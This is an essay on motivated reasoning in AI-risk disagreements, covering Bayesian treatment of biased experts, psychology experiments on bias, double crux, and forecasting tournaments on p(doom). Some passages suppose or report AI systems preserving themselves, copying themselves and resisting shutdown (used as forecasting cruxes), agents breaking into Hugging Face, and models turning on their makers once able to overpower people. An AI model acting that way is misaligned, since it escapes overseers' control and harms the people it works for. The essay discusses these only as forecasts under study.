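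A warning is weaker evidence when the expert wants to find danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and then asks an expert. An unbiased expert warns about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so her warning has a Bayes factor of 4 and should raise the listener's estimate to 31%. A second expert wants to find danger, and half the time he warns regardless of the evidence. He warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, so his warning has a Bayes factor of only 1.5 and should raise the estimate to 14%. If he warned about every model, the estimate should stay at 10%.

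However biased he is towards finding danger, his warning never justifies an estimate below 10%. If he says the model is safe, this is as strong as evidence as the same statement from the unbiased expert, because he says it about 40% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, again a ratio of 4. People are right to take statements against a speaker's interest seriously, provided they know which conclusion that interest favours.

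A person's motives are not grounds for dismissing reasons that other people can check. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a company publishes a safety test of a model it wants to sell, its motive is a good reason to rerun the test, but not to ignore the result.

Readers can check most writing on AI risk only in part. They can follow each step of a long essay on why alignment will fail, but they rely on the author to have looked for objections and reported the good ones. A motive to reach the conclusion is a reason to doubt that the author did this. The remedy is to look for objections the essay may have left out, since the motive doesn't weaken the steps on the page.

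### Accusations from both sides

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng lists several incentives that could lead well-informed people to warn of human extinction. Companies can use fear to push governments into burdening their competitors, or to persuade investors that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Individuals can get attention, play the saviour, or build a business that helps others comply with new rules.

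Most of these are reasons to say that AI is dangerous, which a person can do without believing it, so they would explain exaggeration or lying better than they would explain motivated reasoning. Ng comes closer to motivated reasoning when he describes people who gave mild warnings, received praise, and became more alarmist. He adds that people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. But he also assumes from the start that the dangers are unrealistic. The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is.

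Ng concedes that any specific person's motives are hard to guess, so he says he usually argues about a policy's effects. He also encourages people to state their own motives, and states his own as strong support for the AI community and open-source software.

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate software engineering and, eventually, all valuable work. Its founders published an essay criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's case that AI would cause human extinction. On an effective altruism forum, one reader called the essay's arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, given the company's business. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI. By this reader's figures, MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and it would probably lose its donations if they announced that the risk was very low. The reader raised the salaries only to show how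 easy such accusations are to make, and did not claim that money had shaped anyone's beliefs.

Others objected that the two sides' incentives were very unequal. They argued that someone with these men's experience could earn as much in the AI industry, while a successful Mechanize could make a founder a billionaire. A critic answered that the whole field pays very well compared with work on malaria or factory farming, so people on both sides have a financial stake in the belief that AI matters.

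Yudkowsky replied that he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's public mission twice, in 2001 and the early 2020s, and had kept his job. One of Mechanize's founders also replied, and conceded having far more to gain than Yudkowsky. But the founder had publicly doubted the arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before planning to start a company.

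These dates are good evidence against the first premise, because money can't have caused a belief that came before any prospect of it. Money could still play a part now by making an existing belief harder to give up. The founder also pointed out that staying silent, or starting a company with a safety brand, would have been more convenient. Another reader replied that this counts against deliberate deception more than against motivated reasoning, because people will sacrifice a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves.

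### Explanations that work in reverse

The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov describes five invented people who dismiss existential risk for psychological reasons. He says that there are also rational arguments for dismissing it, which he leaves aside. Each of his explanations has a plausible counterpart that would explain why someone accepts the risk.

| Ivanov's reason for dismissing the risk | A similar reason for believing in it |
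|---|---|
| A manager's income and career depend on AI | A campaigner's income and career depend on the danger |
| A scientist copes with anxiety by denying its cause | An anxious person finds a danger big enough to explain the feeling |
| A young researcher hears confident senior speakers and skips her slides on extinction | A newcomer joins a group that expects extinction and stops voicing doubts |
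| A podcast host can't picture how AI would cause a catastrophe | A film fan pictures it too easily |
| A developer finds worried people as annoying as overconfident activists | A campaigner assumes that every optimist is a lobbyist |

The third case shows that some of these needn't involve a motive. Ivanov's young researcher is afraid of looking foolish, but she also reasons that the speakers know the field better than she does. If they do, she should give their opinion some weight.

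Someone made the general objection in another forum discussion, about a survey in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) disagreed about the risk. One reader had suggested that experts gain from making AI sound dangerous. Another replied that AI developers also gain from making it sound safe, since that protects their profits and reputation. One could even replace AI with nuclear war or climate change without changing the rest of the explanation. An explanation that fits any answer equally well has a Bayes factor of 1, so it can't help anyone decide between the answers.

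However, an explanation can be reversible and still be true. The manager and the campaigner may both be biased, perhaps by different amounts. One commenter who has studied cognitive biases for years thinks the pull towards dismissing the risk is stronger on average, because most people who fear AI also love technology and would be delighted to conclude that building it is safe. The commenter expects severe risk, so is not a neutral judge. We would need measurements to tell which pull is stronger. For instance, if shares make lab employees more optimistic, then in an anonymous survey, employees who happened to join when the company granted more shares should give a lower p(doom) than colleagues in the same jobs who received fewer.

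Accusations may also make people reason worse. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* found that both welcome and unwelcome information persuaded supporters of political parties. Participants randomly assigned to feel adversarial dismissed more of the unwelcome information, and those on opposite sides ended up further apart after considering the same material. If AI researchers react similarly, accusing an opponent of bias could make him more biased.

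### Two people who answer alike

How people respond to new evidence often doesn't reveal whether their reasoning is motivated. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Little models people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. In his model, each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with different prior beliefs who would hold exactly the same views after seeing any evidence. Little also treats the problem formally in a 2025 article, *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating*.

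Suppose Dana and Erik both put p(doom) at 10%. The evidence Dana has seen supports 50%, but she wants AI to be safe, and her wish divides her odds of catastrophe by 9. Erik has no preference either way and arrived at 10% honestly, after studying a long record of failed predictions of doom.

| | Dana, who wants AI to be safe | Erik, who has no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of catastrophe without any wish | 1:1 | 1:9 |
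| Effect of the wish | Divides the odds by 9 | None |
| Stated p(doom) | 10% | 10% |
| After an alarming report (Bayes factor 3) | 25% | 25% |
| After a reassuring report as well (Bayes factor ½) | 14% | 14% |

Nobody could tell them apart by showing them more reports, because multiplying by 3 and dividing by 9 gives the same result in either order. Dana even looks open-minded, since she becomes more worried when she reads something worrying. The only difference is in what her earlier evidence justified, which nobody can look up for AI risk.

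Little concludes that if Dana responds to a report differently from someone with other priors, the difference is no sign of a motive. Little also concludes that she can't clear herself by showing that an unbiased person could have reached her view, because that is always possible.

The wish in this example has the same effect on every occasion. If its effect varied, Dana might discount alarming reports and accept reassuring ones in full, but an honest person who distrusted the sources of alarming reports would do the same. As *Reasoning about climate change* points out, when a report contradicts much of what you know, it can be rational to conclude that its source is unreliable. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review by James Druckman and Mary McGrath, finds that the evidence on the American divide over global warming fits equally well with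 people who want to be accurate and disagree about what is credible. Psychologists have long cited that divide as a clear case of motivated reasoning.

If Dana's wish disappeared and her evidence stayed the same, her estimate would jump to 50%, while Erik's would remain at 10%. In real life, wishes and evidence rarely change separately. An employee who leaves a frontier lab loses a reason to think well of it, but also loses access to its unpublished results and probably talks to different people.

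### Changing the wish and keeping the evidence

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, tested whether people accept claims that flatter their own side because they want to, or because they know more facts in its favour. Democrats and Republicans differ in both respects, so the researchers assigned people to new groups about which nobody had any earlier knowledge. Participants were still more likely to accept information that favoured their own group. ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding partisan bias in judgments of misinformation* gives the number of participants as 1,400, all of them Americans. Participants lost nothing by believing something good about their group, so the result shows that a motive can affect belief, but not how much it affects a decision with serious consequences.

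Another method is to hide the result. Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto ran four studies with 4,010 participants for *Of preferences and priors* (2024). Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant scientific study without knowing its result, and others judged it after learning the result. The blinded judgments provide a benchmark, because nobody can favour a conclusion they haven't seen. People who knew the result departed from that benchmark in favour of their own side. Both their prior beliefs and their preferences contributed, so honest differences in background explained only part of the bias. The same design would suit AI safety, where researchers could rate a test of a new model before learning whether the model had passed.

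A third approach uses messages that contain no information. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler asked people for a guess that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above or below their guess, and they judged whether it came from a reliable source. Because they thought both answers equally likely, they had no reason to trust one message more than the other. They put more trust in the one that favoured what they wanted to believe. Different prior beliefs can't explain this, because each message was relative to the person's own guess.

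What people want and what they expect are the hardest pair to separate, since the two usually go together. Before the 2016 US presidential election, however, many people wanted one candidate to win and expected the other to. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) gave 900 participants evidence about who would win. Participants changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the result they wanted, whether or not it fitted what they already expected. People who expect catastrophe from AI and hope to be wrong are in a similar position. If the finding carries over, they should believe good news more readily than bad, which is the opposite of what their critics suppose.

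Motives can also improve reasoning. In 2002 the psychologists Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan gave people a puzzle in which they chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people turn over cards that could confirm the rule and neglect one that could refute it. For some participants, the rule implied that they would die early or that a threatening stereotype was true. These participants did far better than those given a harmless or pleasant rule, because they were looking for a way to prove it wrong. A lab employee who wants an argument for doom to fail may likewise be the first to find its real flaw, and it would be a mistake to ignore the flaw because of the employee's motive.

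These results don't mean that motives distort every judgment. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) tested for bias by changing the order of information. Two unbiased people who have learned the same things should reach the same view, whatever order they learned them in, because Bayes factors can be multiplied in any order. In the first experiment, participants read about real US ballot measures and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading arguments. Endorsements had a large influence, and people found arguments for their own side more persuasive, much as Taber and Lodge's students did. But the order made no difference, which is what we would expect from people who honestly trust their party's judgment.

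The second experiment gave participants a randomly chosen side to argue, with a bonus for persuasive writing. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for a measure ended up about 7 percentage points more favourable to it than those arguing against. When they knew their side beforehand, the gap grew to nearly 12 points, and about half of the increase arose while they were still reading. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they argue for a living, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, the people in AI most prone to motivated reasoning would be those who debate it most often in public, whichever side they take.

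None of these experiments concerned AI risk, and their participants had little at stake. The experiments confirm that wishes can bias judgment when honest differences have been ruled out. They don't show whether a wish explains why a particular engineer and a particular campaigner disagree, since the disagreement could have other causes.

### Unfamiliar arguments and different forecasts

People may disagree because one side hasn't met the other side's arguments. That would fit Field's survey of experts, which found a link between low concern and unfamiliarity with ideas from AI safety. In the survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI,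 compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. A person can also know the idea without knowing its name, and 51% of the experts agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they may have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried. People who already cared about safety may also have been more likely to respond, and only about 10% of those Field emailed did.

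Field also tested whether a short text could change participants' opinions. Each participant read one of four, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. If scepticism came mainly from not knowing the arguments, reading them should have had more effect, though a five-minute extract can't be expected to teach as much as a course. Ignorance could also help explain concern, because the most concerned experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

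The two sides may simply predict different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which includes long interviews with many prominent figures in AI. They used several language models to break each guest's case into a chain of premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find where the two first diverged.

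| Type of premise | Share of all premises on existential risk | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the range of p(doom), but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and he argues that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt.

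In three-quarters of the arguments, podcast guests left at least one premise unstated, and the language models had to infer it. Values were the premises that speakers most often left out. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains they checked, which suggests the extraction was reliable. But guests may give reasons that sound good in an interview instead of the ones that persuaded them. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

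The results make it less likely that optimists and pessimists agree about what will happen and differ only over how much they care. Motives could still play a part, because wishes most easily influence forecasts and claims about untested causes. Once a model has passed a test, it is hard to keep believing that it failed, but still easy to believe that later models will fail. The study is useful because it shows which premises to test. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both say now what they would expect to see over the next two years if AI were improving gradually.

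### What a good record leaves open

Some forecasts can already be checked. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

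Company leaders had an obvious financial motive to predict rapid progress, but their predictions were nearly right. Anyone who dismissed those predictions because of the motive and trusted the superforecasters, who had no such motive, would have been much further off. The motive was a fair reason to look for better evidence, but not to expect slow progress.

A change of mind is another kind of record. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. Patel named the evidence and changed the forecast a lot in response, as an honest reasoner would. By Little's argument,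 though, this can't show that Patel has no motive, because Dana also changes position when the evidence changes.

Someone who correctly forecasts AI progress can still be wrong about its danger. A simple estimate of p(doom) multiplies the chance that superhuman AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose two people read Todd's scores and both raise their estimate of the chance of arrival by 2035 from 40% to 80%. If the first thinks superhuman AI would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, her p(doom) for that period rises from 10% to 20%. If the second puts that chance at 1%, his rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. Her estimate is still 25 times his, although both drew the same conclusion about progress from the scores.

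The speed of progress is somewhat relevant to the second number. Faster progress leaves less time for alignment research and for governments to respond, although capable AI systems might also speed up that research. Someone who was badly wrong about progress also has reason to be less sure of their other views about AI, including the ones that made it look safe.

The same reasoning can count against pessimists. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* sets out the argument that recent developments should move people away from Yudkowsky's theory of AI, even if they haven't refuted it, because proponents of rival theories claim a better record on near-term progress. How far people should move depends on what each theory predicted. Today's models are mostly helpful, which is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's theory if it implied that they would already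 have turned on their makers, but has a Bayes factor close to 1 if it implied that they would behave well until they could overpower people. Todd's scores also can't distinguish between two theories that predicted the same pace of progress and differ only over what machines will do once people can no longer stop them.

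## What researchers do to guard against distortion, and whether it works

Outsiders can rarely tell a motivated belief from an honest one, so people who work on AI risk put more effort into preventing bias than into proving that someone is biased. Their methods range from private habits of thought to rules about who may own shares. Zenker (2018), writing about legal decisions, counts a method as successful only if it changes a decision and the new decision meets an independent standard, such as the law. Nobody has such a standard for judging estimates of p(doom), so most of the evidence that a safeguard works comes from other fields.

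A safeguard also protects only one part of a person's thinking. If biases compound, as Herd argues, a researcher who judges every paper fairly but reads only what her friends recommend can still end up far from the truth.

### Making an unwelcome conclusion easier to face

The engineer who drifted away from a paper about failing safety methods never got as far as judging it. One safeguard is to treat reluctance to read something as a warning sign. When she notices that she keeps putting a paper off, she can write down why and read it for half an hour anyway. She may find that she dislikes the author, or dreads what she would have to change if the paper were right. This only helps if she notices her reluctance, and reluctance isn't always a sign of bias, since people also put off papers that are badly written.

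Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Leave a Line of Retreat" addresses the dread by advising people to plan how they would live if the unwelcome claim were true before they ask whether it is. The engineer might plan to tell her manager, ask for a transfer, and live on her savings if the company refused. A campaigner might plan to return to teaching, and expect to keep most of his friends, if the risk turned out to be 0.1%. Yudkowsky thinks that imagining a bad situation takes less courage than judging how likely it is, and that the judging is easier afterwards.

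The closest experiments test self-affirmation, in which people think about something they value before reading a threatening message. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that this made people slightly more willing to accept health messages (*d* = 0.17). Planning what to do if an unwelcome answer is true may have a similarly small effect. But vividly imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so someone who rehearses only catastrophe may come to expect it. Planning for a good outcome too reduces this risk.

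Julia Galef, who co-founded CFAR, recommends a more general attitude in her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*. She contrasts soldiers, who defend a position, with scouts, who try to draw an accurate map and are glad to find mistakes in it. To check whether they are judging evidence fairly, she suggests people ask whether they would believe a study if it had come out the other way. To check whether they have borrowed an opinion, they can ask whether they would still hold it if their friends dropped it. To check whether they are clinging to an old plan, they can ask what a stranger who took over their job today would do.

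Kunda found that accuracy goals generally improve reasoning, which supports Galef's approach, but this doesn't show that reading a book gives anyone a lasting wish to be accurate. People can also become attached to seeing themselves as scouts, and those who are proud of having no stake in the answer may stop checking whether they have one.

### Considering the opposite

Galef's question about a study with the reverse result has better experimental support than the rest of the list. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran one experiment on how people assess new evidence and another on how they test impressions of someone's personality. In the first, people with strong views on the death penalty read studies for and against it. The researchers told some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have given the same rating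 if the same study had found the opposite. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

The difference makes sense if people already think they are being fair, because telling them to "be unbiased" then gives them nothing to do, while the other instruction gives them a comparison to make. An engineer who has dismissed a worrying result because the test was artificial can ask whether she would have raised that objection to a reassuring result. If not, to be fair she has to apply it to both or to neither. This can still fail if she imagines the opposite result half-heartedly, and it doesn't help with studies she never read.

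A more demanding exercise is to argue for the other side. One person who had debated religion with a friend online for months suggested swapping positions. They did so for about a week, and two weeks later the friend said he had become an agnostic atheist. This is a single story, told by the person the friend came to agree with. It also doesn't show that swapping sides leads people towards the truth. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people moved towards whichever side the researchers had randomly assigned them to argue, so arguing the other side may replace an old bias with a new one. The exercise is most useful to someone who has already spent years arguing for one side.

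### What training achieves

Psychologists have also tried to teach people to avoid bias. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a training video and a computer game that gave players practice and personal feedback. Two months after a single session, the game had reduced the biases it covered by at least 24%, and the video had reduced them by at least 19%. The researchers measured bias with tests, and the people taking them knew they had been trained.

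Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training has an effect when nobody is reminding people about bias. Business students in Paris trained by playing a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. At another time, in an ordinary class, they worked through a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In the case, they ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race despite a history of engine failures. Anyone who compared two graphs with different scales could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold, but the story and the prize money encouraged students to race.

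Of the 108 students who did the case without training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had trained first. The training seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still wrongly chose to race. The original article reports a 29% reduction, but the journal's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%, which matches the percentages above.

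The researchers did not assign students to groups at random. Students chose their own training sessions and were grouped by whether they trained before or after the case, so keener students could have trained earlier. However, the effect was at least as large among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case (48.0% against 72.7%). It showed little sign of fading among students who had trained six or seven weeks before the case.

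*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, describes a study by Balazs Aczel and colleagues that compared teaching people about biases with teaching them to spot similar situations. After four weeks, the second method had improved a combined score for four statistical errors, but neither method had a significant lasting effect on any single bias.

An hour and a half of training is short enough that alignment researchers could reasonably try it. But students who got the racing case wrong had failed to look for an answer that was in the data, whereas a researcher estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe may have looked at all the available evidence and still have to guess.

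### Finding the question that would change both minds

Opponents can notice objections that a person working alone has avoided. CFAR developed a method called double crux to make conversations between them more productive. A claim is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would change your mind about the main question. Two people who disagree each list their cruxes and look for a shared one that one person thinks is true and the other thinks is false. They then try to settle that claim instead of the original one. The method is aimed at biased judging of evidence, because people must say what evidence would persuade them before they see it.

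Suppose Nadia puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and Tom puts it at 1%. Nadia begins by arguing that advanced AI systems will try to preserve themselves. Tom says such arguments wouldn't move him, because clever arguments about the future are usually wrong. When Nadia asks what would, he says he would worry if an independent evaluator showed that a model could copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. Nadia expects this to happen by 2030, and admits she would be less worried if years of progress went by without it. They have found a double crux, a question whose answer could change either of their minds, and they write down their estimates.

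| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds this by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Risk if the evaluator finds it | 29% | 5.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 19% | 0.5% |

In each column, the current estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by the probability given to each outcome. Nadia's 25%, for example, equals 0.6 × 29% + 0.4 × 19%. If she had said that a positive finding would raise her estimate and a negative one would leave it unchanged, she would have been planning to count only one kind of evidence. Both of them can use this to check for bias without knowing the true risk.

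But resolving the crux won't settle their argument. The gap between them is 24 percentage points now, and it will narrow to 23.5 points if the evaluator finds these abilities and to 18.5 if not. Most of their disagreement is about what happens after a machine has these abilities. People's views on AI risk usually rest on many considerations, and perhaps no single one matters much. People can also offer a respectable-sounding crux in place of the real one, which might be loyalty to colleagues. CFAR's method has many enthusiastic users, but no controlled trial seems to have compared it with ordinary discussion.

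Some careful writers also give two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one adjusted for what other people think, so that readers don't count the same opinion twice. Ben, who had no evidence of his own, could have told Carla, "My own figure is 10%, but I say 25% because I trust Ana." Carla would then have counted Ana's evidence once and arrived at 25% instead of 50%.

Some deference is reasonable. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with the same prior beliefs must agree once each knows the other's probabilities and knows that both know them. People working on AI risk don't start from the same prior beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to Nadia and Tom, but they can still treat each other's opinions as evidence. The weakness of giving two estimates is that nobody can fully remove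 their friends' influence from the first.

A single number can also hide how little its author knows. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* proposes that people report two figures, "belief" and "plausibility". If a six-sided die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen, your belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, and the plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 60% shows, by the gap between the two, how much they don't know. What people want to be true can still affect both figures, and a wide enough range can never turn out to be wrong.

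### A tournament, and then a longer argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to get people with different views on extinction to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone on 59 questions. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate online groups before the two groups met. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

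The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the superforecasters' final medians, which were 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Individual estimates varied far more. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

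The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

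| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

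Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes, similar to Nadia and Tom's, was whether METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

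The groups mostly disagreed about timing and what kind of reasoning to trust. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the fact that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones, as humans did with many large mammals. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect social pressure or a sensible assumption that peers would have learned something.

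The Forecasting Research Institute researchers had deliberately chosen people who disagreed strongly, most of whom had heard the main arguments before. Motives may have kept both sides from changing their minds, as the researchers mention, but even an honest person has no reason to move when the other side says nothing new. The selection of participants was also lopsided. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had suggested the worried experts, so the group may represent that community better than it represents worried experts in general.

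Adversarial collaborations in other fields have changed people's beliefs somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% called it complicated. Those scholars typically ran a study together and got new data, while the AI groups had only each other's arguments. Sceptics in the AI project said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics changed their minds as they said they would.

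### Keeping score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

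One such surprise favours the experts' view of AI progress by a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 1. The four benchmarks don't count as four separate surprises, because fast general progress would raise all of them. The Irish Times reports that the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks superforecasters are probably nearer the truth on catastrophe, though she doubts that anyone's estimate is very informative about the world. The superforecasters' record on AI progress is a reason to be less confident that they are nearer the truth on catastrophe.

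However, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. With so few questions about AI, a real link could have gone unnoticed, but the scores don't currently support either group's p(doom).

The exercise gives firmer support to averaging. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Averaging partly cancels the errors of a forecaster who wants AI to be safe and one who wants to be proved right about danger, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the group shares. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, conducted before a summit in February 2026, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. A reader of the survey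 pointed out that people who work on present-day AI ethics were unlikely to attend that summit.

Forecasters don't always miss AI progress by so much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test, partly because some forecasters hadn't extended existing trends. Todd, who scored a later period, found much larger misses.

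The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. Asking the same people again shows who changes their mind and when. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters rated the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale, nine months after first doing so. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half of the gap between them. A steady supply of news seems to have narrowed disagreement more than eight weeks of argument did, although this question is much less contentious than extinction.

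LEAP also separates forecasts of progress from forecasts of danger. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two people can therefore find out whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do. Superforecasters no longer seem less worried than experts about smaller harms. They gave a 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

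Asking AI models for forecasts might avoid human motives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a median of 6% for a catastrophe on that scale by 2050, three times the human experts' 2%. Harford later quoted a figure below 5% from this project. The models have no careers to protect, and in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But frontier labs trained them on human writing, including the published p(doom) figures. Their estimates also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so someone who wanted a particular answer could choose a model that gives it.

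### Disclosure, recusal and money

Institutions can't see into people's heads, so their safeguards mostly deal with conflicts of interest that outsiders can check.

Disclosure can help readers allow for a writer's bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. Arvind Narayanan, for example, mentions in the Normal Tech article criticising p(doom) figures that he advises LEAP. But readers are poor at judging how much to allow for bias. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. These advisers gave higher figures when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Later work by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure can help in another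 way, because advisers who know they must disclose a conflict of interest often avoid having one.

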